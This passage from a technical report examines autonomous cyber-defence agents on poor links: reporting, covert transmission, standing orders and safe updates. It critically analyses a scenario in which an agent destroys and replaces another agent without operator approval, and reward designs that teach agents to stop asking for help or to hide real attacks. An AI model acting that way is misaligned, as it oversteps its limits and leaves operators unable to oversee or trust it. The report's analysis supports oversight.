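6. **Detailed records that the command node has asked for** (1,250 bytes each).

With three requests and ten actions, the first five items take 2,900 bytes. That leaves room for six detailed records, or fewer once the radio adds its addressing and error correction.

Repeated alerts are easy to shorten. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes a method that keeps the first alert in a run and counts the rest, which loses only the timing of the later alerts. Timing can matter, since forty failed logins suggest a program if they happen within a second but a forgetful person if they are spread over a month. Adding the time of the last alert would take only a few more bytes and preserve most of the timing information. Another option is to send less precise numbers. *Lossy Compression of Network Feature Data*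 (2026) explores this for measurements extracted from network traffic, aiming to save space while keeping the data useful for analysis.

Messages between agents are the most compressed. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), five agents defend separate parts of a simulated network and send each other eight-bit messages. Five bits show which agents' networks have been sources of malicious activity, two give the security level of the sender's network, and one shows whether the sender is free to act. The hourly link could carry 11,250 of these messages. An operator could tell from them which part of the network was in trouble, but not what the agent had done about it.

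### How old the information is

A report can be accurate when the agent writes it and wrong by the time an operator reads it. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, survey research on measuring this. The age of the operators' information at time $t$ is

$$\Delta(t)=t-u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the time at which the agent wrote the newest report they have received. The age grows by one minute per minute and drops whenever a newer report arrives. On the hourly link, it stays near zero while the link is open and then climbs to 55 minutes. The average over the hour is about 25 minutes.

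Sending reports more often can make the operators' information older, because reports queue behind one another. Take a link that stays open and needs an average of ten seconds to send a report. If reports arise at random, sending times vary randomly and the oldest report always goes first, the average age is

$$\Delta=S\left(1+\frac{1}{\rho}+\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho}\right),$$

where $S$ is the average sending time and $\rho$ is the fraction of the link's capacity in use. At 10% of capacity the average age is 110 seconds, because reports are rare. At 90% it is 102 seconds, because they wait in the queue. The best value is about 53%, which gives 35 seconds. An operator who demands as many reports as the link can carry will therefore know less about the present than one who asks for about half as many.

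Letting a new report interrupt one that is already being sent cuts the average age from 102 to 21 seconds at 90% of capacity. But Yates and colleagues also show that this can backfire when every report takes the same time to send, because reports may keep interrupting each other before any gets through. It is safer to finish sending the current report and replace only those still waiting.

A new status message can replace an older one, since nobody needs last hour's battery level once this hour's has arrived. Action records should not be replaced, because operators need the whole sequence to judge what the agent did. The agent should therefore keep action records in a separate queue and hold each one until the command node confirms receipt.

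Age also doesn't measure whether information is wrong. An hour-old report that a vehicle is parked may still be correct, while a ten-second-old report that malware has reached only one computer may already be wrong. *Age of Changed Information* (2021) examines whether age alone is a sufficient measure and discusses alternatives, including the "age of incorrect information". The idea is to count only the time during which the receiver's information is wrong. Operators can't calculate this because they don't know when the situation changed. The agent can estimate it by comparing the present situation with its last report, and send a new report when the difference matters.

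The command node should display an age beside every fact, such as "radio computer healthy, 52 minutes ago". The age depends on the agent's clock, so malware that can set the clock forward can make an old report look fresh. The command node should therefore also record when each report arrived.

### Storing reports and checking where they came from

When the link is down, an agent can save its reports and send them later, an approach known as store-and-forward. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019), in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, want agents to keep compressed records of the attacks they detect and of how well their responses worked. The agents would upload these records to a central store once they reach a place with more power and bandwidth. A full procedure might run as follows:

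1. The agent gives each record a time and the next sequence number.
2. It signs the record with a secret key.
3. When the link opens, it sends the most valuable records first.
4. The command node checks each signature, discards any record it has already received and lists the missing numbers.
5. The agent may delete a record only after the command node has confirmed receipt.

Step 5 fails if the storage fills up first. Participants in the Prague workshop warned that equipment in the field may have so little storage that it discards useful data before it returns from a mission. When storage runs short, the agent should delete routine records first and keep a count of those it deletes.

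De Lucia and colleagues also suggest splitting stored information into fragments and spreading them over many devices, so that an enemy who captures a few devices can't reassemble it. If some of the devices are destroyed, the operators may not be able to reassemble it either, unless the agents store spare fragments.

The signature in step 2 only partly protects against forgery, because it shows only that the writer had the agent's key. Malware that controls the agent can probably use that key to sign false reports. An enemy without the key can't write a valid message but can still block genuine ones. A blocked report is better than a forged one, because the operator at least knows that it is missing.

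An enemy can also record a genuine report that all is well and send it again the next day, with its valid signature. Sequence numbers expose this replay, because the command node has already received that number, but they don't expose a message that the enemy has held back and delivered late. Such delays are especially dangerous with orders. Suppose the operators tell the agent to isolate the steering controller while the vehicle is parked, and an enemy delays the order until the vehicle is moving. Each order should therefore carry an expiry time and the conditions under which it applies.

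### How a report can expose the agent

Reporting conflicts most with stealth when the link is being watched. Kott accepts that an agent may have to stop working with others when malware can observe its communications. Communicating may let an enemy with a radio receiver locate the vehicle, or let malware on board find the agent.

Encryption hides what a message contains but not that someone has sent it. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) works out how much a sender can transmit without being noticed. A watcher listens to a noisy channel and tries to tell whether the sender, here the vehicle, is transmitting. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a false alarm when the vehicle is silent and $\beta$ the probability of missing a transmission. A watcher who merely guesses has $\alpha+\beta=1$, so the vehicle tries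 to keep $\alpha+\beta$ above $1-\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$.

The watcher can add up faint evidence from every symbol the vehicle sends. To stay hidden over $n$ symbols, the vehicle has to limit its power per symbol to about

$$P\le\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise power at the watcher's receiver. A weak signal carries information roughly in proportion to its power, so the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to $n\times 1/\sqrt{n}=\sqrt{n}$. If the vehicle can safely send 100 bits in one minute, it can send only about 1,000 in 100 minutes. If it keeps trying to send more than this, the watcher will almost certainly detect it or the command node will fail to decode some of its messages.

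This square-root law assumes Gaussian noise and a secret that the vehicle and the command node already share. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes exceptions for other kinds of channel, including one that carries information in the timing of messages. But the law is a good reason for operators not to assume that an agent can avoid detection when sending a large log by sending it slowly enough.

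Operators also have reason to decide how old their information may become, instead of asking for reports as often as possible. In *Covert Communications with Constrained Age of Information* (2020), the sender adjusts how often it transmits to be as hard to detect as possible while keeping the average age of information within a limit. In *It Is Rude to Ask a Sensor Its Age-of-Information* (Crosara, Laurenti and Badia, 2023), an eavesdropper captures some of the reports, and the sender balances the age of the receiver's information against the age of the eavesdropper's.

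De Lucia and colleagues propose protecting messages from malware inside the network by splitting each one into small pieces, disguising the pieces as normal traffic and sending them by different routes. The command node's address would also change over time, following a rule known to every agent. Each measure has a drawback for the operators. If a message has ten pieces and each arrives with a probability of 95%, all ten arrive only about 60% of the time, so the agent has to send spare pieces. Disguised traffic may also look like malware to the other agents. An enemy who takes over one agent learns the rule for finding the command node.

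The timing of reports can also reveal information. If the agent transmits only when it detects something, malware on board can use a transmission as a sign that it has been detected. Sending messages of equal length on a fixed schedule would hide this, but it would also give a radio receiver more to detect. A fixed schedule is therefore probably better against malware on board, but probably worse against an enemy trying to locate the vehicle.

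### Twenty-eight seconds without the operators

An appendix to the reference architecture by Kott and colleagues reprints a scenario by De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott in which several of these problems occur together. Three cyber-defence agents, Blue-17, Blue-19 and Blue-23, each protect a device such as an Android phone. Malware gets into Blue-17's device while the enemy is disrupting communications. The times in the scenario are illustrative and don't represent the speed of real equipment.

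| Seconds | What happens | What the operators know at the time | What they could reconstruct later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The malware gets in and Blue-17 doesn't notice | Nothing | Perhaps the route, from recorded traffic |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity | Nothing | What Blue-17 observed |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks the command node what to do | At most, that Blue-17 suspects a compromise | Whether the request arrived |
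| 3 | With no reply, Blue-17 asks the other two agents, which receive the message at 5 seconds | Nothing new | The request, from Blue-17's and Blue-19's logs |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting | Nothing new; if they replied, they may assume it has their answer | How long it waited |
| 12 | It diverts the malware into a decoy system | Nothing new | What the malware did in the decoy |
| 23 | A late reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid signature | Nothing new | The reply, if Blue-17 kept it |
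| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software | They still count Blue-23 as one of their agents | Blue-17's reason, but perhaps not whether it was right |
| 28.3 | It installs a fresh copy of itself on Blue-23's device | They don't know that a different agent now protects the device | Which version it installed |

Even with a perfect link, three seconds would be too short for a person to read the request, think about it and answer, though an automated command node might manage it. The time limit therefore determines whether a human can take part, and the operators should choose it separately for each kind of action.

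The final steps are the most troubling. Blue-17 concludes from the invalid signature that an enemy may control Blue-23. But malware controlling Blue-23 could probably have signed correctly with Blue-23's key. The signature may instead have failed because jamming damaged the message, Blue-23 had an outdated key or someone else sent the reply as Blue-23. If an invalid signature is enough to have an agent destroyed, an enemy can get healthy agents destroyed by sending badly signed messages in their names.

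Overwriting Blue-23 may also destroy the evidence that could settle the question. Blue-17 could have refused further messages from Blue-23 and saved a copy of Blue-23's software and log before changing anything. The timeline shows no new request to the command node at 23 seconds, although by then the original malware was contained and Blue-17 had more time.

The scenario also conflicts with the rule elsewhere in the reference architecture that an agent may take destructive actions only on its own computer. De Lucia and colleagues may regard replacing a compromised agent as an exception. If so, operators should treat the power to replace agents as one of the most dangerous they can grant, because malware that took over Blue-17 could use it to replace every other agent in the network.

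#### An agent that learns not to ask

De Lucia and colleagues worry that Blue-17 might learn from such experiences that requests to the command node are "generally fruitless" and stop making them. An agent that learns from rewards could easily reach this conclusion. Suppose it asks only when

$$r\,G>c,$$

where $r$ is its estimate of the chance of a reply, $G$ is the benefit of a reply and $c$ is the cost of asking in time and exposure. Let $G$ be 20 units and $c$ be 1. On a good link with $r=0.9$, asking is clearly worthwhile. After 50 unanswered requests under jamming, the agent might estimate $r$ at 2%. Asking then appears to bring a benefit of 0.4 units at a cost of 1, so the agent stops.

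The agent may be right to stop asking while the jamming lasts, but it then gets no replies from which to learn that the link has recovered. An enemy could teach it to stop asking by jamming only its requests. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of informing the operators, who may learn something from a request even if their reply never reaches the agent.

Another small design in the same reference architecture shows how a reward can accidentally discourage requests for help. Its agent, AgentX, manages decoy servers and can send a "cry for help" to other agents or people. Part of its reward is the number of justified cries divided by the number of false ones. With ten justified cries and two false ones, this ratio is 5. If the agent stays quiet in its five least certain cases, leaving six justified cries and one false one, the ratio rises to 6, although the agent has failed to report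 four real attacks. The agent would learn to ask for help mainly when it was already sure and needed help least.

The simplest remedy is to make reporting a fixed rule that learning can't change. The agent could still learn how long to wait for an answer and test the link with short scheduled messages. If the agent is built on a language model, its notes on past incidents must not be able to change the rule either, since a note that "the command node does not answer" could discourage reporting just as a learned reward could.

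### What silence means

Operators who hear nothing from an agent have to judge whether the cause is the link or the agent. Bayes' rule shows how much the condition of the link matters to that judgement. As an invented example, suppose operators think there is a 2% chance that an enemy controls the agent, and the agent then misses a scheduled report.

| Situation | Sound agents miss a report | Compromised agents miss a report | Chance of compromise afterwards |
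|---|---|---|---|
| Good link, one missed report | 1% | 90% | about 65% |
| Jamming, one missed report | 40% | 90% | about 4% |
| Jamming, three missed reports, independent of one another | 40% each | 90% each | about 19% |
| Ordered radio silence, any number | 100% | 100% | 2% |

On the good link, a missed report is 90 times as likely from a compromised agent as from a sound one, so one missed report raises the odds of compromise from 1:49 to 90:49, or from a probability of 2% to about 65%. Under jamming, a missed report is only $0.9/0.4=2.25$ times as likely from a compromised agent. Three independent missed reports then multiply the odds by $2.25^3\approx 11.4$, which raises the probability of compromise from 2% to about 19%.

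The three losses are unlikely to be independent, because jamming that blocks one report will probably block the next. In the extreme case, jamming blocks either all three reports or none, and a compromised agent misses either all three or none. Three missed reports are then no more evidence than one, and the chance of compromise stays at about 4%. The operators can learn more by checking nearby vehicles on the same frequency. If those vehicles' reports are getting through, jamming is unlikely to explain the missing ones.

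These figures assume that malware usually stops the reports. Well-designed malware would keep sending them, since a missing report attracts attention. If only 10% of compromised agents miss a report on the good link, one missed report raises the chance of compromise to about 17% instead of 65%, and a report that arrives on time barely lowers it.

During ordered radio silence, the lack of reports is not evidence either way, but the risk of compromise still grows with time. If the chance that the agent is compromised starts at 2% and an enemy has a 0.1% chance of taking it over each hour, the chance of compromise rises to about 6.6% after two days. The command node should therefore raise its estimate during a long silence, even an expected one. The operators and the agent should agree beforehand when radio silence will start and end, so that a missing report counts fully as evidence once the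 silence is due to end.

### Standing orders for lost contact

With no link at all, the operators can still predict some of what the agent will do, provided they have agreed on its instructions beforehand. At the Prague workshop, LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier proposed a research programme based on this idea. They wanted to help people work with distant agents when bandwidth is scarce or when emission control, a military limit on transmissions, restricts what the agent may send. Their model describes four levels of autonomy:

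| Level | What the agent does | What the operators can know or do |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Acts at once, perhaps without reporting | They know the reflexes in advance but can't override them |
| Routine with a default | Waits for an order; if none comes, follows a preset default based on its own sensors | They know the defaults and can override some when communications allow |
| Shared decision | Waits for information from outside and has no default | They or another source must supply the information |
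| Delegation | Reports that it can't handle the task and passes it on | They, or another agent, take over the task |

Which levels are used would depend on how much the agent may transmit. A reflex works in complete radio silence, while delegation needs a working link. The routine with a default is the most useful when contact is lost, because the operators can work out what the agent is likely to do without hearing from it. They can do this only roughly, since the agent acts on sensor readings that they can't see and that malware may have falsified. A shared decision is unsuitable for an urgent threat, because an agent without a link might wait until the attack is over.

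LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier adapted the model from work on aircraft cockpits, where Thales Avionics had tested it in a demonstrator. They admit that applying it to agents was the most controversial part of their plan, and they report no experiment with cyber-defence agents. They also call for compact messages designed around each mission, which engineers would have to test in realistic simulations and training exercises. These exercises would also be a good test of the sending order for the 11-kilobyte link, since operators would quickly discover which missing facts led them to wrong decisions.

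More recent work on the tactical edge, meaning front-line units with unreliable connections, has focused on making agents effective without people. *EdgeAgentX* (2025) proposes agents that learn together across a military network without sending all their data to one place, to improve the network's speed and capacity. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) builds on defence-funded research that aims for fully autonomous defence with less need for human intervention. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), agents on a simulated network learn to exchange information with one another. These methods may help an isolated agent survive, but operators may not be able to understand the messages that agents use to help each other choose actions.

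Standing orders for the vehicle with the hourly link might look like this:

- **When they apply:** after two scheduled openings without a valid message from the command node, unless the team has ordered radio silence.
- **What the agent may do:** block connections, quarantine files and restore settings from approved copies.
- **What it may not do:** delete the only copy of any data, overwrite another agent or isolate the steering controller while the vehicle is moving.
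- **What it must keep:** a record of every decision, including decisions to wait, and a count of anything it deletes to save space.
- **What it does when contact returns:** send the hash of its log and a list of actions that nobody can undo, discard expired orders and keep defending the vehicle until the command node confirms that it is taking over.

The orders should take effect when valid messages stop arriving, even if the radio is still receiving a signal, or an enemy could keep them from applying by sending noise. Jamming can still bring them into force, so it would be unwise to give the agent extra destructive powers just because it has been alone for a long time. Its instructions and knowledge of the mission also get older during that time, which weighs against the argument that it needs those powers because nobody else can help the vehicle. If a destructive action is necessary during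 a long silence, the operators should have named it and its conditions before the vehicle left.

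## Deciding whether to update the agent

When an isolated vehicle regains contact, its agent may have a malware list that is weeks old and rules for a mission that has since changed. Kott gives no procedure for deciding whether the agent needs an update. The operators have to find out what is wrong with it and then judge whether a change would do more good than harm.

### Four kinds of update

Operators can change an agent's threat knowledge, its goals and rules, its model or its code. The times below are rough estimates for a team that already has its tests ready.

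| What changes | Example | Time to prepare | Main risk | Testing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat knowledge | A new entry in the malware list | Minutes to hours | The entry matches a harmless program, or crashes the agent | Load the entry into a real agent and run ordinary software beside it |
| Goals and rules | A ban on isolating the steering controller while the vehicle is moving | Minutes to hours | The rule conflicts with another or has an effect nobody foresaw | Replay past incidents, and have a second person review the wording |
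| Model | A retrained detector or a new language model | Days to weeks | The agent gets worse at something it used to do well | Compare the old and new models case by case |
| Code | A repair to the part that isolates computers | Days to weeks | The agent or its computer fails to start | Test every type of hardware, including start-up and rollback |

An agent can often take in new knowledge or rules without stopping, as Kott wants. New code usually requires a restart, which leaves the computer briefly undefended unless a second copy of the agent takes over.

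A model can sometimes be updated faster than the table suggests. In December 2022, a British and American team retrained a drone swarm's model at the ground station and updated it while the drones were flying, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFRL gave no figures for how well the retrained model worked.

Even a quick change, such as updating a malware list, can be unsafe. The list is only data, but the agent's program has to read it, and an entry the program can't handle may crash the whole computer.

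### Finding out what is wrong

If the agent on the battle management system fails to stop malware from copying the vehicle's orders, it may be outdated, misconfigured, compromised or just unlucky. The team can often tell which by replaying the incident with a clean copy of the agent at base.

| Condition | What the replay shows | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | A clean copy of the same version also misses the malware, but a copy with newer knowledge or code stops it | Update |
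| Misconfigured | The clean copy stops the malware until the team loads the vehicle's settings into it | Correct the settings |
| Compromised | The clean copy stops the malware even with the vehicle's settings and learned knowledge | Reinstall from a trusted image |
| Unlucky | The clean copy makes the same decision, and reviewers who see only what the agent knew agree with it | Leave alone |

The inputs for the replay should come from independent logs. An agent built on a language model can respond differently to identical inputs, so the team needs to repeat the replay. If the clean copy stops the malware in only six of ten runs, the agent on the vehicle may have failed by chance. Failed attestation or a report that contradicts an outside log would be stronger evidence of a compromise.

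Operators can easily mistake a misconfiguration for a more serious problem. If someone enters the maintenance calendar in local time but the agent's clock runs on universal time, the agent may treat part of every maintenance session as an attack. Attestation will pass if the team approved the faulty calendar, and updating the malware list won't fix the error.

Good agents have poor records by chance more often than operators might expect. An agent that stops 90% of attacks has about an 8% chance of missing at least two out of five. In a fleet of 30 such agents that each face five attacks, two or three will have a record this poor even though nothing is wrong with them. Adjusting those agents to catch the attacks they missed could make them worse at catching others.

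Choosing the wrong remedy can also do harm. Reinstalling an outdated agent produces a clean agent with the same weakness. Sending an ordinary update to a compromised agent may show the enemy what the team has discovered.

While the cause is unclear, operators can restrict the agent, for instance by letting it block connections but not delete files. They should retire it if no available update would make it worth having, for example because its performance scores show that it disrupts more missions than it saves, or because the vehicle's computer is too old to run any version that still receives repairs.

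### Weighing the update against the wait

An update that would help can still be a bad idea today. The team should install it when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the expected loss from a faulty or intercepted update, plus the cost of downtime:

$$p_wH_w>p_fH_f+p_iH_i+D.$$

- $p_w$ is the chance that, during the wait, the vehicle suffers an attack that the update would have stopped, and $H_w$ is the harm from that attack.
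- $p_f$ is the chance that the update is faulty, and $H_f$ is the harm it would then do.
- $p_i$ is the chance that an enemy intercepts the update and exploits it, and $H_i$ is the harm from that.
- $D$ is the cost of downtime while the agent restarts.

Suppose new malware is spreading. The team could add an entry to the malware list or repair the code that the malware exploits. In either case, the team could instead wait a week.

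| | New list entry | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from waiting | 3% × 1,000 = 30 | 3% × 1,000 = 30 |
| Faulty update | 1% × 500 = 5 | 5% × 800 = 40 |
| Intercepted update | 0.1% × 2,000 = 2 | 0.1% × 2,000 = 2 |
| Downtime | 4 | 10 |
| Loss from updating now | 11 | 52 |
| Decision | Update now | Wait |

The rule is slightly biased against installing the code repair now, because the team will probably install it eventually and have the downtime then. Suppose that a week of testing cuts the chance of a fault from 5% to 1%. Installing the repair next week would then cost 8 + 2 + 10 = 20 units, which brings the total for waiting to 30 + 20 = 50. Installing it now costs 52, so the two options are nearly tied.

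Installing the list entry today makes the choice much easier. If the entry stops two-thirds of the attacks, the loss from attacks during the week's wait for the code repair is 10 units instead of 30. This brings the total loss for waiting down to 30 units, while the total for installing the repair now is still 52. A quick and fairly safe update can therefore give the team time to test a slower and riskier one.

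The weekly chance of an attack, $p_w$, is the hardest number to estimate, partly because it can jump when a repair becomes public. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the weakness that the repair removes. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, cite a Google report that attackers now use language models and agents for this work. If publication raises $p_w$ from 3% to 10%, the expected loss from waiting is 100 units, and the team should install the code repair at once despite its 5% chance of a fault.

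### Faults shared by a whole fleet

The calculation so far concerns one vehicle. Suppose a team updates 1,000 vehicles, and each has a 1% chance of failing because of the update. If the failures are independent, about ten vehicles fail and the others can cover for them. But vehicles that run the same software usually share its faults. In the extreme case, the average is still ten failures, but there is a 99% chance that no vehicles fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once, which is more than any reserve can replace.

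A staged rollout reduces this risk. The team updates a few agents, waits, and widens the rollout only if they stay healthy. If a fault affects a fraction $f$ of hosts, the chance that at least one of $n$ trial hosts reveals it is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

A trial of 20 agents has an 88% chance of revealing a fault that affects 10% of hosts, but only an 18% chance of revealing one that affects 1%. Adding a second stage of 200 agents raises the chance of revealing the rarer fault to 89%, and the team would need 299 trial agents in all to reach 95%.

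A fault that affects 1% of hosts also does less damage if the team misses it, since it affects about ten vehicles out of 1,000. But those ten may be the command vehicles, all with the same unusual radio. The trial group should therefore include every important type of hardware rather than be chosen purely at random.

Each stage also delays protection for the rest of the fleet. The team might wait an hour between stages for an urgent list entry and a week for new code. The formula also assumes that the fault appears during the trial and that someone notices it. A crash is easy to notice, but an agent that no longer detects a certain kind of malware appears to work normally, so the team should run test attacks on the trial vehicles before widening the rollout.

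### How a data file crashed 8 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that runs on customers' computers. The company ships Falcon's code and built-in AI models as numbered versions. Between versions, it sends data files that describe new kinds of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

On 19 July 2024, one of these data files did so. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure through these steps:

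1. In February 2024 a new version of Falcon added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20.
2. The testers' data had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon had no reason to look for the missing input.
3. CrowdStrike sent out several data files of this type. They also had wildcards in that field and caused no trouble.
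4. On 19 July it sent out a file with a specific pattern to match in the 21st field. The program that checked new files assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 inputs, so it approved the file.
5. Falcon tried to read the 21st input, read past the end of its list of 20 and crashed Windows.

More than 8 million Windows systems got stuck in a restart loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Ten days later, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

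The file came from CrowdStrike, so a signature check would have accepted it. Testing that file on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike had stress-tested one sample file when it introduced the new type, but relied on the flawed checking program for later files. It also released the faulty file without a staged rollout. Customers could already choose when to install new versions of Falcon, but had less control over the data files.

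#### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed

CrowdStrike's build tools now check that the number of inputs matches, and Falcon checks the length of the list before reading from it. The company tests every new data file of this type and releases it in stages, pausing between stages to look for crashes or a surge of false alarms. SecurityWeek reported that a CrowdStrike vice-president described the staged releases to Congress.

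CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that Falcon can now also detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and put it into a safe mode without human help. Customers can set separate update schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, or keep a system on a particular version of the data files. Staying on one version avoids faulty new files but also misses information about new attacks, so the company has in effect passed part of the update decision to its customers.

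Microsoft has worked on recovery and on limiting the damage a security product can do. In August 2025 it released Quick Machine Recovery, which can send a repair to computers that no longer start Windows. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) also announced a way to restore a computer to its exact state at an earlier time, and tougher requirements for antivirus drivers.

A larger change came on 17 November 2026, when Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced the general release of a platform that lets security products watch and block activity from outside the kernel. A crash outside the kernel should stop only the security product. Falcon is due to support the platform in the first quarter of 2027, but CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu describes the platform as a way to "augment" protection in the kernel, so some of Falcon will probably stay in the kernel.

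CrowdStrike defends operating in the kernel by arguing that attackers operate there too. The argument is reasonable and applies equally to a cyber-defence agent that fights malware on its own computer. But the more of the computer an agent can reach, the higher $H_f$ is for every update, and the more testing each update should get.

### The outages of November 2026

Grantham-Philips and colleagues, reporting for the Associated Press, describe a string of outages in November 2026 at organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them.

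The NSA's outage is the only one publicly linked to hurried patching. In October an alert went out about weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used by websites all over the world. AI had helped to find them, and organisations rushed to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, then failed to "come back up" as expected. The agency said that its network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true if the maintenance consisted of installing the patches.

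Microsoft's outage, by contrast, came from a fault that had been present for months. In July the company updated the servers that direct traffic to its Microsoft 365 services. The update passed its load tests and ran worldwide without trouble until 12 November. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to three conditions that coincided that day: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the servers that handle email, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers could normally have handled all three.

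When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which then failed in the same way. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding within two hours. The load tests had missed the fault because they focused on servers with fewer processor cores, and the fault was worse on newer machines with more cores. According to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the disruption lasted almost 24 hours.

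A staged rollout would have caught this fault only if one of the stages had included a similar overload. If the conditions for a fault occur on a random 1% of days, a seven-day trial has about a 7% chance of including them, however many hosts take part. For a cyber-defence agent, the rare condition is likely to be a serious attack, which is when a failure would do the most harm.

The operators could also keep a few agents on the previous version for some weeks. If the new version fails under load, these agents won't fail with it. They would lack the latest repairs, though, so the team should choose vehicles that are unlikely to be attacked.

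Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI makes attacks much easier but is not quite as good at fixing weaknesses as at exploiting them. If so, defenders will have more urgent updates to install and less time to test each one. Rollback then becomes more valuable because it limits the harm from faults that testing missed.

### Delivering the update

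An enemy who can send an agent a false update can control it, so the agent has to verify where each update came from. Cappos did some of the early work behind The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates that grew out of flaws he and Justin Samuel had found in Linux update tools. The Internet Engineering Task Force's SUIT standards serve a similar purpose for small devices with little memory. A complete delivery might run as follows:

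1. The team writes a manifest, a short file that lists the update's hash, size, version number, expiry date and intended computer, along with any other software it needs. Several people sign the manifest with keys that they keep offline.
2. The vehicle downloads the manifest and checks the signatures. It requires a minimum number, such as two out of three, so a thief who steals one key can't approve an update.
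3. It refuses any version older than the installed one. Otherwise an enemy could send a genuine old version with a known weakness. It also refuses an expired manifest, so that an enemy can't go on presenting last month's update as the latest.
4. It downloads the package, stops if the download exceeds the stated size, and checks the hash.
5. It installs the new version beside the old one and tests it on a few recorded attacks. The old version keeps defending the computer.
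6. It activates the new version at a time when a brief gap in protection would do little harm, such as when the vehicle is parked and there is no incident in progress.
7. The new version sends a health report, and attestation confirms which software is running.
8. If the new version keeps crashing or fails its checks, a small separate program restores the old one.

The Update Framework covers the first four steps and leaves installation to the software that uses it. SUIT manifests can also contain the installation instructions, so a small device can follow signed commands instead of needing its own elaborate installer.

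The program in step 8 has to judge on board whether the agent is healthy. If it restored the old version whenever the command node failed to confirm the update, an enemy could undo every update by jamming the link.

Rollback also conflicts with the check in step 3, because a vehicle that rejects every older version can't return to one. A common solution is to keep the previous version on board and allow a return to it until the new one has proved reliable. After that, the vehicle permanently rejects the old version. If a fault appears later, the team can reissue the old code under a higher version number. Microsoft's engineers did something similar in November. Their normal rollback could not quickly remove a change from July, so they wrote a new update that restored the earlier behaviour.

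#### Separate keys and separate servers

The Update Framework uses different keys for different jobs. One set is used to approve the packages, and another to approve the list of versions that belong together. The list matters on a vehicle with an agent on each computer, because without it an enemy could combine a new agent on the radio computer with an old one on the steering system, both genuine but unable to work together. A third key is used to sign a fresh timestamp at regular intervals. This key has to stay online, but a thief could do little with it alone.

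The root keys determine which other keys the vehicle should trust, so losing them is far more serious. If an enemy obtains enough root keys to approve a change, the specification advises the team to assume the enemy has already taken over the machines.

Uptane adapts this design to vehicles with many onboard computers. One server stores the packages, and another determines which package each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main computer checks the signatures from both, so an enemy who controls only one server can't install software of their choice. Uptane's designers intended it mainly for civilian cars and trucks, but suggest it could also work for military ground vehicles.

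None of this guarantees that an update arrives or that it is good. An enemy who controls the link can always block updates, though the vehicle can notice that it has received none. Uptane is not designed to catch malware inside a package that the team has signed. CrowdStrike's faulty file would also have passed the signature, version and hash checks. The test in step 5 might have caught it on a spare machine or in a sandbox, but running the test on the computer's own kernel would have caused the crash.

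### Agents that learn in the field

An update can erase what an agent has learned during a mission. Suppose an agent has learned over three weeks that the fuel system sends a burst of traffic every morning. If the update replaces all the agent's knowledge with the standard set, the agent will raise false alarms about that traffic again. Keeping all of its knowledge avoids this, but also keeps any false entries an enemy has planted.

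The team should therefore store learned entries separately from approved ones. After the update, the team can test the learned entries with the same replays that expose poisoned entries, and restore those that still help. This is harder if the agent has learned by changing the numbers inside its model, because the team cannot simply copy those changes into a different model. It would have to keep the examples the agent learned from and train the new model on them. An agent built on a language model may keep written notes, which can be carried over to a new model, though the new model may interpret them differently.

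Another option is for agents to collect examples in the field but do the learning at base, as the British and American team did when it retrained its drones' model at a ground station. People can then test each change before any agent uses it. However, an agent on a vehicle that is out of contact would not receive the updates.

#### Why certification may lapse

A certificate applies to the version the certifiers tested. CrowdStrike puts each new version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification tests, using the data files current at the time. The data file that crashed Windows came out five months after the version that introduced the mismatch. It needed no new certificate because it changed no code, but it made a certified program do something the certifiers had never tested.

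An agent that learns can drift from its tested state even if the team never updates it. Recertifying it after every new entry would be impractical, but the original certificate would eventually become meaningless if the agent were never recertified. A compromise is to certify the agent's limits separately from its judgement. A small program that doesn't learn could prevent the agent from isolating the steering controller while the vehicle is moving, whatever the agent has learned. The certificate for that limit would remain valid as long as the program and its rules stayed the same.

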